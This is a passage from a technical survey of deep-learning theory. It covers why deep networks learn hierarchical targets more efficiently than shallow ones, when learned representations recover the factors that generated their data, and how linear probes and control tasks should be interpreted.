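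Nichani and colleagues also proved that, for the target ReLU(xᵀAx) with a matrix A like the one in the example above, a two-layer network can match the three-layer network's accuracy only if its width or its largest weight grows faster than any polynomial in d. Gradient descent with stable step sizes would take too many steps to produce weights that large. For polynomial g, they conjecture, but have not proved, that the number of examples a two-layer network needs is a power of d whose exponent grows with the degree.

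These results concern very large d. Even for the most favourable matrices A, the error bound includes a term that shrinks only as d^(−1/6), which is still 0.1 when d is a million. The theorem also excludes matrices in which a few eigenvalues dominate, because xᵀAx would then no longer be close to normally distributed.

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) had already shown that a three-layer network can learn quadratic features from about d² examples, using many gradient steps in the first stage instead of one. More generally, if the feature is a polynomial of degree k and g is a polynomial of degree q, the network needs about d^k examples, while a kernel method needs about d^(kq). The feature must be spread over many terms, such as a sum of d/k products that each involve k different inputs, so the result doesn't cover a single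 sparse parity.

### Several quadratic features

A target can depend on r quadratic features through a function g(xᵀA₁x, …, xᵀA_r x). The procedure above fails on such a target, because every unit in the second hidden layer receives the same number, and one number cannot encode r features. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024), Fu, Nichani and colleagues start the weights w_j at small random values instead of zero, so different units receive different mixtures of the features. One gradient step on about d⁴ examples then recovers the space that the r features span. Each feature, though quadratic in the input, is a weighted sum of the trained activations.

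This works only if g curves in all r directions and has almost no linear part. If g were mostly linear, the gradient step would extract only the one combination of features that g adds up. For a polynomial g of degree p, a kernel method needs about d^(2p) examples.

The learned features are also reusable. After the first stage, the network can learn a different polynomial of the same features, and the number of additional examples it needs depends on r and p but hardly on d. Fu and colleagues compare this to pretraining, where a model learns general features on one task and then needs little data for another. However, the guarantee requires a very wide network, with the number of random features at least of order d⁶.

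### Reducing the dimension in steps

In the results so far the first layer stays random. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train it as well, on targets designed to reward doing so. Their hierarchical Gaussian targets take d independent, normally distributed inputs and compute the label in three steps:

z = Wx

h = a·P(z)/√(d^ε)

y = g(h)

The matrix W reduces the d inputs to a vector z of d^ε weighted sums, with ε between 0 and 1, so z is linear in the input. The polynomial P, of degree k, transforms each sum separately, and the weight vector a combines the results into a single number h, which is a non-linear feature. The function g then turns h into the label. A network that learns z, then h, then g faces problems of dimension d, then d^ε, then 1.

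Finding W takes about d^(1+ε) examples, which is the number of entries in W. Fitting h, a polynomial of degree k in d^ε variables, then takes about d^(kε) examples. The last step, fitting g, takes very few because g has only one input.

Suppose d = 10,000, ε = ½ and k = 3, and ignore constants. Then z has 100 entries. Finding W takes 10,000^1.5 examples, or one million, and learning h takes 100³, also one million. Dandi and colleagues work through the same exponents with g = tanh and a polynomial P that has quadratic and cubic parts. The three kinds of model compare as follows on that target.

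| Model | With 1 million examples | With more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | No better than a constant guess | Quadratic part at 100 million, cubic part at 1 trillion |
| Two-layer network | Finds W and fits the target up to degree 3 in z | Next part, of degree 6 in z, at 1 trillion |
| Three-layer network | Finds W and h, and fits the whole function | No further parts to learn |

Reducing 10,000 dimensions to 100 helps the two-layer network as much as the three-layer one. But the two-layer network has no layer in which to compute h, so its output weights must approximate tanh(h) directly as a polynomial in 100 variables.

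The three-layer theorem covers a restricted version of this procedure, which trains the layers one after another on fresh data and sets all the weights in a to 1. The second layer takes one large gradient step, which the algorithm rescales using the covariance of the first layer's activations. Dandi and colleagues note that without this rescaling, plain online SGD would need about d^(2kε) examples for the second layer. In the worked case that is a trillion examples, which would eliminate the advantage over a two-layer network.

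The target must also give the lower layers a signal. The theorem requires y to correlate with h and P to have a quadratic part. A label equal to the sign of h₁h₂h₃, a parity of three such features, violates the first requirement for the same reason that parity is hard for shallow networks to learn.

Targets with more levels should allow more reductions, from d to d^ε₁ to d^ε₂ and so on, but the proof is only partial. It assumes that the layers below have recovered their features perfectly when a layer learns the next one, so it doesn't show that errors stay small when many layers learn in sequence.

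### The Random Hierarchy Model

Language suggests a different sort of hierarchy, in which sentences consist of phrases and phrases of words. The Random Hierarchy Model, which Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simple artificial grammar of this kind. It starts from a label and replaces it with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from the m strings that its production rules allow. It then replaces each of these symbols in the same way, using the rules for the next level. After L rounds, the resulting s^L symbols are the input. The learner has to work out the label from them without seeing the intermediate symbols.

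Usually two different symbols cannot produce the same string, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the input to the label. Strings that come from the same symbol are called synonyms. A network that learns to treat synonyms alike has in effect computed the hidden symbol above them, which is generally a non-linear feature of the input.

Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that a deep network needs about m^L examples and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With s = 2, L = 3 and m = 4, the input has eight symbols, and the estimates are 4³ = 64 and 4⁸ = 65,536. If there are four possible labels, the grammar can generate 65,536 different inputs, so the shallow network would need about as many examples as there are inputs. With a fourth level, the estimates become 256 and 4.3 billion.

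The figure m^L comes from how a network can detect synonyms. The label's probabilities are the same whichever of two synonyms appears in a given position. For strings that are not synonyms, the probabilities differ by about m^(−l/2), where l is the level counted from the top. At the bottom level of the example, this difference is 4^(−3/2), or 1/8. Detecting it against random noise takes on the order of 8² = 64 examples.

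Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, turned this argument into a proof for deep networks. Their convolutional network has one layer per level and learns from inputs and labels alone. Starting at the bottom, each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of s symbols at its level. Its output approximates the label's probabilities given that group, so synonyms produce nearly the same vector, and the next layer uses these vectors in place of the hidden symbols. The network never recovers the symbols themselves, only stand-ins that distinguish them. (Recovering the true generating factors is a separate problem.)

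The proof shows that about m^L examples are enough, up to factors that grow more slowly, under several conditions:

- Every symbol has exactly m production rules, every level has the same number of symbols, and no two symbols can produce the same string.
- No string is too rare, and strings that are not synonyms differ in their label probabilities by about m^(−l/2) or more. Ren and colleagues show that this is very likely for one way of drawing the rules at random.
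- The designer of the network knows s, so that each layer can process the right groups of symbols.

The guarantee is weak for small grammars. One of the extra factors is V²m²sL, where V is the number of symbols per level. In the example above, with V = 4, this factor equals 1,536, which raises the bound from 64 to more than the number of possible inputs.

The other half of the conjecture, that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, is still supported only by heuristic arguments and experiments, so nobody has proved that the Random Hierarchy Model separates deep networks from shallow ones.

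### A separation with both halves proved

For a different kind of target, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both that deep networks can learn it and that shallower ones cannot. With eight inputs, each +1 or −1, their deep quadratic function is a weighted sum of three levels:

f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈

f₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈

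f₃ = x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The weights make every level contribute equally to the variance. On its own, f₃ would be the parity of all the inputs and very hard to learn. But a first layer can learn the pairs in f₁ from their correlation with the label, a second can multiply pairs to get the terms of f₂, and a third can multiply those terms to get f₃. This extends the idea behind staircase functions and leap complexity. Each layer can combine several features the network has already learned, so the number of inputs in a product can double from one layer to the next.

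A network with a constant number of layers fails for large d because its output is always close to a polynomial of fairly low degree, while at least a third of the target's variance lies in products of at least √d inputs. This half of the proof assumes polynomial width, limits on the size of the weights, and a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. The half about learning uses a special training procedure that tests products of the features found so far and discards those that don't appear in the target.

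### Labels for the intermediate steps

All of these targets have lower-level features that correlate with the final label. Without that correlation, a learner could still make progress if the training data labelled the intermediate features directly. Daniely (2026) proves a theorem for this situation in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*.

Each example in Daniely's setting can have many labels. The labels form a hierarchy, which the learner doesn't know. Labels on the first level are simple functions of the input, and those on each later level are simple functions of labels below them. "Simple" means the label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial. For images, a low-level label might be "curved line" and a higher one "leaf".

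The network has a residual stream, like a transformer, and it trains one layer at a time. The first layer learns to predict the first-level labels. Later layers make those predictions more reliable, until they are accurate enough to serve as inputs for learning the second level, and the process repeats for each higher level. If the polynomials have bounded degree and moderate coefficients, the number of examples, the size of the network and the training time all grow only polynomially.

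The hierarchy can be very deep. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely constructs a set of labels that lets the network learn to compute it. Earlier theorems covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Such a result would be implausible without the intermediate labels, because the circuit could compute a cryptographic function whose outputs alone reveal almost nothing about how it works.

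The drawback is that every training example must come with all its labels, including the intermediate ones. Daniely acknowledges that real datasets usually give only one label per example, even when several apply, but argues that people supply many of the missing ones. Someone who can recognise a car can also point out its wheels and windows, and each of these labels reveals a little of how the brain recognises cars. On this view, the internet contains an enormous number of such labels, from very simple to very complex, and language models succeed largely because of them.

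Daniely formalizes the argument by modeling the brain as a layered circuit and each label as a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons in one layer. With enough labels per layer, the hierarchy that the theorem needs almost certainly exists. But if the circuit has 1,000 neurons per layer, k is 3 and all inputs are possible, the formula gives roughly six million labels per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The labels people give probably don't sample every stage of their own processing either. People can name wheels and windows, but they have no words for most of what happens between the retina and the recognition of a wheel. The theorem shows that the right intermediate labels would be enough to learn very deep functions, but it is still a hypothesis that human data contain them.

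### How close this is to ordinary training

Every learning guarantee in this section applies to networks whose layers are trained separately, and in several the first layer stays random. This makes the mathematics manageable because, with the other layers fixed, training one layer on top of random features is often a regression problem with a single minimum, as in the proofs for the Random Hierarchy Model and for Daniely's label hierarchies. In ordinary training, all the layers change at once, and each change in a later layer alters the gradients that reach the earlier ones.

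Some evidence suggests that networks learn in similar ways whether their layers are trained one at a time or jointly. Dandi and colleagues trained three-layer networks one layer at a time on their hierarchical Gaussian targets, using standard minibatch gradient descent without the resets and rescaling that their theorem requires. These networks still beat the best possible two-layer network. They also trained all three layers jointly by backpropagation and found signs of the same successive reductions in dimension. These experiments used the same artificial targets as the theory, so they provide little evidence about images or text.

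Ren and colleagues informally describe when training one layer at a time should work. The label has to correlate with the lower-level features, and fitting the label has to produce features that later layers can use. A lower layer also must not fit parts of the target that belong to higher layers, because later stages cannot undo the mistake. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the structure of the grammar prevents that mistake.

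In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li described a case where training one layer at a time fails. Joint training can recover, because once the higher layers fit their part of the target, the gradient corrects the errors in the lower ones. They call this backward feature correction, and their proof that deep networks can learn this way relies on a highly specialised algorithm. Daniely also considers layer-by-layer training a limitation and expects joint training to work better. If so, these theorems may overstate the number of examples real networks need, but we can't check this without a comparable theorem for ordinary training of deep networks, and none exists.

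## When a network recovers the factors that generated its data

A picture of a ball on a table depends on a few hidden quantities, called factors, such as the ball's position, its size and the direction of the light. If z is the list of factors, the picture is x = g(z), where g is an unknown non-linear function that turns them into pixels. In the proof for the Random Hierarchy Model, the network learned only stand-ins for the hidden symbols behind its input. The result would be stronger if the network's activations contained z itself rather than a scrambled version that satisfies the training objective equally well.

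Whether a network can recover the factors that generated its data depends on whether its representation is identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering the factors. The theory usually assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so if the factors are not identifiable, more examples won't help.

### Why independent factors are not enough

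Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent and looks for a transformation of the data whose outputs are also independent. If g is linear and at most one factor has a normal distribution, this recovers every factor up to order and scale. ICA can't separate two or more normal factors from each other because independent normal factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

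If g can be any smooth, invertible function, the problem affects every distribution. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a way to scramble any set of independent factors:

1. Transform each factor separately so that it has a standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting vector.
3. Transform each coordinate back to the distribution that the factor in that position had originally.

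Suppose two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, have the values 0.5 and 0.9. The inverse of the standard normal distribution function turns these into 0 and 1.28, a 45° rotation gives −0.91 and 0.91, and the distribution function itself turns those into 0.18 and 0.82. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the originals. If a function g generated the data x from the original factors, then a function that undoes these three steps and applies g generates the same data from the new factors. Nobody who sees only x can tell the two explanations apart, and other angles of rotation give more of them.

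*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains an even more general construction, which Darmois published in 1952. For any two measurements x1 and x2, the construction keeps x1 and replaces x2 with its percentile among examples with the same x1. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x1, so the two are independent. This works even if the true factors were not independent, so finding independent components is not evidence that they are the true factors.

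One remedy is to restrict g, the function that maps the factors to the data. Gresele and colleagues require that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions, which excludes many of the solutions that mix the true factors together. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) also treats identifiability as a property of the functions and distributions that a model allows.

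Another remedy is to use extra information, such as when or where each example arose. Suppose the data come in known segments, and the variances of the factors change between segments while g stays the same. The log-density of the data then contains one term for each factor and one for how much g stretches space at that point. Subtracting one segment's log-density from another's cancels the stretching term and leaves a weighted sum of simple functions of the factors. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments vary enough, these functions in any two solutions that fit the data must be linear transformations of each other. In the simplest case, the functions are the squares of the factors, so the signs of the factors remain unknown.

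### Contrastive learning and classification

Common training objectives can supply similar information. Contrastive learning uses pairs of related examples, such as two crops of the same photograph, and needs no labels. Its usual loss, InfoNCE, falls as the representations f(x) and f(x̃) of a pair get a larger dot product than those of unrelated examples. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that a network which minimises this loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. They assume that:

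- different factors never produce the same data;
- the factors are spread evenly over a sphere;
- given one example's factors z, its partner has factors z̃ with probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so similar factors are more likely.

With a very large number of unrelated examples, minimising the loss amounts to fitting a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) to this one, where τ is a constant in the loss. The two match only if f(x)·f(x̃) equals τκ z·z̃ for every pair. A function that preserves all dot products up to a constant can only rotate, reflect and rescale.

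Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten factors and a random network as g. A linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, compared with 67.0% for a regression on the raw data. The result for the learned representation stayed above 98% when they used distributions the theorem doesn't cover. It dropped sharply when the overall distribution of the factors was more concentrated than their distribution within a pair, because related examples were then no more alike than unrelated ones.

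Ordinary classification can recover factors too, according to Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that g is again injective and that each class forms a cluster on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z) around a centre v_c. The objective is cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier by the negative log of the probability it gives the correct class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

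log p(c | x) − log p(c′ | x) = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z

A perfectly trained classifier outputs these probabilities. Its last layer is linear, so the left-hand side is also a weighted sum of its activations. If there are enough classes and their centres point in enough directions, the equations can be solved for z. The activations are then a linear transformation of the factors. These factors include an example's position within its cluster. The labels don't record this position, but the network can still recover it because it affects the probabilities of the other classes.

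In simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance with 5 factors, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. With 5 factors and much tighter clusters, it explained only 65.5%.

### Many tasks and one linear output layer

A network that performs many tasks at once faces a similar constraint. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) took a series of noisy measurements of D hidden factors, passed each measurement through a fixed non-linear function, and gave the results to networks. For each task i, the network had to decide on which side of a flat boundary the true factors z lay (whether c_i·z > b_i). These boundaries are flat in the space of factors but generally curved in the space of raw inputs.

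A linear output layer then makes the factors linearly decodable, for the following reasons:

1. Because of the noise, the best answer to task i is a probability. It depends on c_i·μ − b_i, the distance from the boundary to μ, the best estimate of the factors.
2. The output layer computes this probability by passing a weighted sum of the activations, w_i·a, through a sigmoid, a fixed S-shaped function. The true relation between distance and probability has almost the same shape, so w_i·a must be roughly proportional to the distance.
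3. Each task therefore makes one weighted sum of the factors available as a weighted sum of the activations. If at least D of the boundaries have independent directions, these equations determine μ.
4. Solving linear equations requires only weighted sums, so each entry of μ is itself a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant.

Suppose there are two factors, and the tasks are to decide whether z1 > 0 and whether z1 + z2 > 0. The activations must supply both z1 and z1 + z2, up to scale. Subtracting the first from the second gives z2, although neither task tests z2 alone. The output layer cannot undo the non-linear mixing of the factors in the input, so the earlier layers must undo it.

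The noise is essential because, without it, every correct answer is 0 or 1, and the outputs indicate only the side of the boundary, not the distance from it. Recurrent networks trained without noise did not develop the continuous map of the factors that they learned with noise. When there were few tasks, more noise during training improved the readout, even though it made the networks less accurate on the tasks.

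Vafidis and colleagues froze trained recurrent networks and fitted linear probes for two factors. The median r² was 0.97 when the probes trained on the whole range of factors, and 0.96 when they trained on three quadrants and were tested on the fourth. The networks had trained on all four quadrants, so the second result tests whether the same readout works everywhere, not whether the networks can handle new inputs. Probes performed badly when there were fewer tasks than factors. Transformers did almost perfectly once the number of tasks reached the number of factors, while recurrent networks sometimes needed more tasks.

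The theorem also predicts that with many random tasks, the directions for different factors become perpendicular. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) find the same arrangement in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* by asking which activations let a simple linear readout learn new tasks with the fewest errors. When training examples are scarce, the best arrangement also shrinks the factors that are less informative about the labels.

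### Next-token prediction

A language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs, and it too computes them with a linear last layer. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, which may depend on one another. They show that a model trained perfectly to predict the next token has a final representation of approximately the form

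f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

The vector in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concept values, and p(c | x) is the probability of that combination given the text x so far. The model therefore recovers the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a linear transformation, rather than the concepts themselves. If two texts clearly differ in one yes-or-no concept and in nothing else, their representations differ along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why researchers often find single directions for concepts.

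The approximation requires that the output vectors of the tokens point in enough different directions, and that the text together with the next token almost determine the concepts. It also requires a suitable set of tokens that hardly change the probabilities of the concepts. This last condition is awkward because such tokens carry little information about the concepts.

The linear transformation can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a language model's representation typically has a few thousand numbers, so the matrix A has no inverse. The theorem alone then doesn't guarantee that every probability can be decoded.

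Liu and colleagues checked one consequence in language models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. For 27 concepts, they compared the directions between contrasting words with the weights of linear classifiers for those concepts. Each concept's direction closely matched the weights of its own classifier and matched those of the other classifiers much less. This is fairly weak evidence, since the directions and classifiers came from the same word pairs.

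### The argument from transformer architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear features follow from the transformer architecture, whatever the training objective. Attention layers move information between tokens through linear maps, and the output layer is also linear. A feature that passes through such a map must therefore lie in the same subspace in every context.

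This proves little as a theorem, because its definition of a "communicable" feature already includes being linearly decodable. It doesn't show that a transformer must communicate any particular feature this way. A feature could also pass through the non-linear units inside a layer before it needs to be linearly decodable.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A non-linear output layer thus permits linearly decodable features but doesn't require them, as the multi-task argument would predict.

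That argument applies directly only to the last hidden layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends identifiability to earlier layers, whose activations pass through further non-linear steps before reaching the loss. The guarantee is approximate and holds only up to rotations and other rigid motions. It also depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances.

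### Winner-take-all layers

Making the last hidden layer winner-take-all can remove the remaining linear ambiguity. The units in such a layer form groups, and in each group the most active unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves a result for factors that are categorical, such as shape and colour. If the layer has one group per factor and one unit per category, and the network solves enough tasks perfectly, then each group represents one factor and each unit one category, with only the order undetermined.

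The case of two factors with two values each shows why. Each group then has two units, so it can transmit one bit. For the four combinations to remain distinguishable, each group must encode the first factor, the second factor or their XOR. A network that encoded the first factor and the XOR would keep all the information, but no weighted sum of the two gives the second factor. The linear output layer needs both factors, so each group must encode a different one.

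Training doesn't always find this solution. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly and recovered every category. With fewer than 20 tasks, no run reached perfect performance. On images of coloured shapes, three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the others recovered 26 and 28. Those runs used an added penalty on the output weights. Without it, the units corresponded less cleanly to categories.

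### How well the assumptions hold

A representation with M dimensions needs at least M + 1 different outputs. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its representation has around a thousand dimensions. Image classifiers may not meet it. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions before its output layer, but ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, has 1,000 classes, so the labels determine at most part of the representation.

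Classifiers nevertheless make some unlabelled factors linearly decodable. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify only the category of the object in each image, then fitted linear readouts to predict other factors. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of these factors.

| Dataset and factor | From raw pixels | From a trained convolutional network |
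|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| MPI 3D (photographs), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Position in dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, is almost linear in the pixels, so the network could do little to make it easier to decode. The other factors became much easier to decode, though random non-linear features in an untrained network might account for part of the gain. On ordinary photographs, linear readouts predicted most human-annotated properties better than chance. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true factors behind the images.

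The assumption that g is injective often fails. An object hidden behind another does not appear in the image, a symmetrical object looks the same at several orientations, and a writer's intention may never appear in the text. Reizinger and colleagues also left out periodic factors such as orientation, which networks may store along curves. Irrelevant factors seem less of a problem. When Gutheil and colleagues added five factors that no task depended on, all five runs recovered the relevant ones.

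Near-perfect training may not be enough either. If two models with this kind of linear output layer give exactly the same probabilities, and their outputs are diverse enough, their final representations are linear transformations of each other. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the representations can be far from linearly related when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In its example, each class is a cluster of representations near its own output vector, and a second model has the same clusters but assigns them to different classes. As the output vectors get longer, both models give the correct class a probability close to one and their losses approach zero, yet no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. The relative positions of the clusters affect only the tiny probabilities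 of the wrong classes, which barely change the loss.

This resembles multi-task training without noise, where confident answers also hide the distances. Nielsen and colleagues found such dissimilar representations in image classifiers trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, although the models performed about equally well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance based on log-probabilities and proved that models close by that measure have similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) addresses the same problem, since separately trained models almost never match exactly. Language models may be less affected than image classifiers, because the next token is often uncertain.

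Other evidence suggests that the theoretical conditions are stricter than necessary for consistent results. In *I Don't Need u*, Willetts and Paige (2021) repeatedly trained models to encode and reconstruct images, starting from different random weights. Models that grouped the images themselves learned representations about as repeatable as those of models given the labels the theory requires. The architecture and training method may favour one of the many solutions that fit the data, but a repeatable solution does not necessarily match the factors that generated the data.

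### What a linear transformation leaves undetermined

Even when all the assumptions hold, most of these results guarantee only that the network recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Suppose the factors are an object's horizontal position h and vertical position v. One weighted sum of the activations then gives h, and others give v, h + v and 3h − v. Such a guarantee provides no reason to regard h as a feature and h + v as a mixture. A probe trained on labels for h will succeed, and so will one trained on labels for h + v.

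A general linear transformation can also change lengths and angles. Two features may be perpendicular in one network and 30° apart in another that gives the same outputs, so the angle alone is weak evidence of how the features are related. The contrastive theorem gives a stronger guarantee here, because rotations preserve angles.

Identifying the direction of each factor requires a further assumption. If the factors are independent and not normally distributed, linear ICA can separate them once the non-linear part of the problem is solved. Contrastive learning can recover separate factors if the similarity between related examples depends on the choice of axes. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, the correlation between matched learned and true factors averaged 98.6% when this condition held and 58.3% when rotated versions of the factors were indistinguishable.

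For language models, researchers usually assume that only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders use this assumption to choose directions. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same 27 concepts. For each concept, they looked for the single learned feature that best matched the concept's probability, as estimated by a supervised linear classifier. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder.

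## What a probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe does not show which quantities a network represents as separate features, even when the network's activations are a linear transformation of the factors behind its data. The probe's accuracy also depends on the labels, the training data and what the probe can compute by itself, so experimenters have to separate these influences from the network's contribution.

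### A probing experiment from start to finish

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model for parts of speech. Their labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. They ran about 40,000 of these sentences through ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and recorded the activation of its first layer at every word. They kept ELMo's weights fixed.

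The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplied each activation vector by a matrix, added a constant for each tag, and turned the 45 totals into probabilities. Training adjusted only the matrix and the constants. The probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words in sentences outside the training set.

The held-out test is essential because a linear probe with more inputs than training examples can usually fit any labels. The choice of what to hold out also matters. If the experimenter holds out whole sentences, most of the test words still occur in the training set, so a probe can identify a word and output its usual tag. Holding out every occurrence of some words prevents this.

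Another common check is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. An untrained layer still gives each word a distinctive vector, so a probe can learn each word's usual tag from it. Training the network accounts only for the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which limiting the probe's training data helped distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

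A probe's result can depend on the choice of labels, as it did for networks trained on the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it states the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. One study of "gender" in language models used word pairs such as king and queen, while another used sentences that reveal a bias about nurses, so a result from one may not apply to the other. The dataset can also change the result. Word vectors from the GloVe system solved 75% of the analogies in one test of linear structure but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

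### The case for strong and for weak probes

A small non-linear probe trained on the raw input of the XOR network would learn XOR itself, so its perfect score would show only that the input determines the answer. Hewitt and Liang point out that the same applies to any layer that preserves all the information in its input, because a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

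There is also an argument for using the strongest probe available. Let z be the label and h the activation, and let the probe's loss be the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. This loss cannot fall below H(z | h), the uncertainty about z that remains when h is known. Therefore

H(z) − loss ≤ I(h; z)

where H(z) is the uncertainty without h, and I(h; z) is the information that h carries about z. Every probe gives a lower bound on this information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. From this point of view, a weak probe is just a poor measuring instrument. Some researchers also prefer non-linear probes because a network may store useful features non-linearly.

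No layer carries more information about the label than the raw input does, so an ideal probe would do at least as well on the pixels of a photograph as on any layer of an image classifier. Researchers usually want to know what a layer has contributed, so they need to limit what the probe can compute, and the result depends on the limit they choose.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, and a probe supports only the lowest two. The lowest claim is that some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations. The next is that a decoder from a stated class reaches a stated accuracy. Higher levels concern whether researchers have found the feature's actual direction, whether changing it changes the output, and whether an explanation in terms of features predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

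### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

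| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and accuracy on the random tags by more than 21 points. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not make the non-linear ones more selective here. Using fewer hidden units did, as did training on fewer sentences, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary tags.

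The results were less clear for a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always followed one of three rules, pointing to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. On the real task, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler probe reached 89.0%, but the first had a selectivity of −0.7 and the second 6.6. The extra accuracy could come from grammatical structure that ELMo stores non-linearly or from the probe's own computation, and selectivity alone is not enough to tell which.

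Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because it makes the identity of each word easier to read.

Control tasks of this kind measure how well a probe can memorise, but a probe can also compute features itself. For example, a probe with two hidden units can compute the XOR of two features that are each linearly decodable, even though it is far too small to memorise random tags for thousands of words. High selectivity therefore doesn't rule out that the probe, rather than the network, computed a simple feature.

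### Labels that are easy to guess

A probe can also score well without using the activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes on six language models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In one task, the prompt named an object, and the probe predicted the object's usual colour from the residual stream. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Its answer counted as correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses. No object appeared in both the training and test sets.

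The probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the six models, but these scores do not show that the models represent the colours of objects. Nadaf shuffled the labels, so that each object had a fixed but arbitrary colour, and trained the same kind of probe again. These control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, and did at least as well as the original probes on every model. The scores are high because there are few common colour words, so ten guesses cover nearly all of them. A probe that ignores the object and lists the most frequent colours scores about 0.88.

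Nadaf's test objects had not appeared in training, so a high score on this control shows that the labels are easy to guess. In Hewitt and Liang's control, by contrast, most of the test words had appeared in training, so a probe could score well by memorising their labels.

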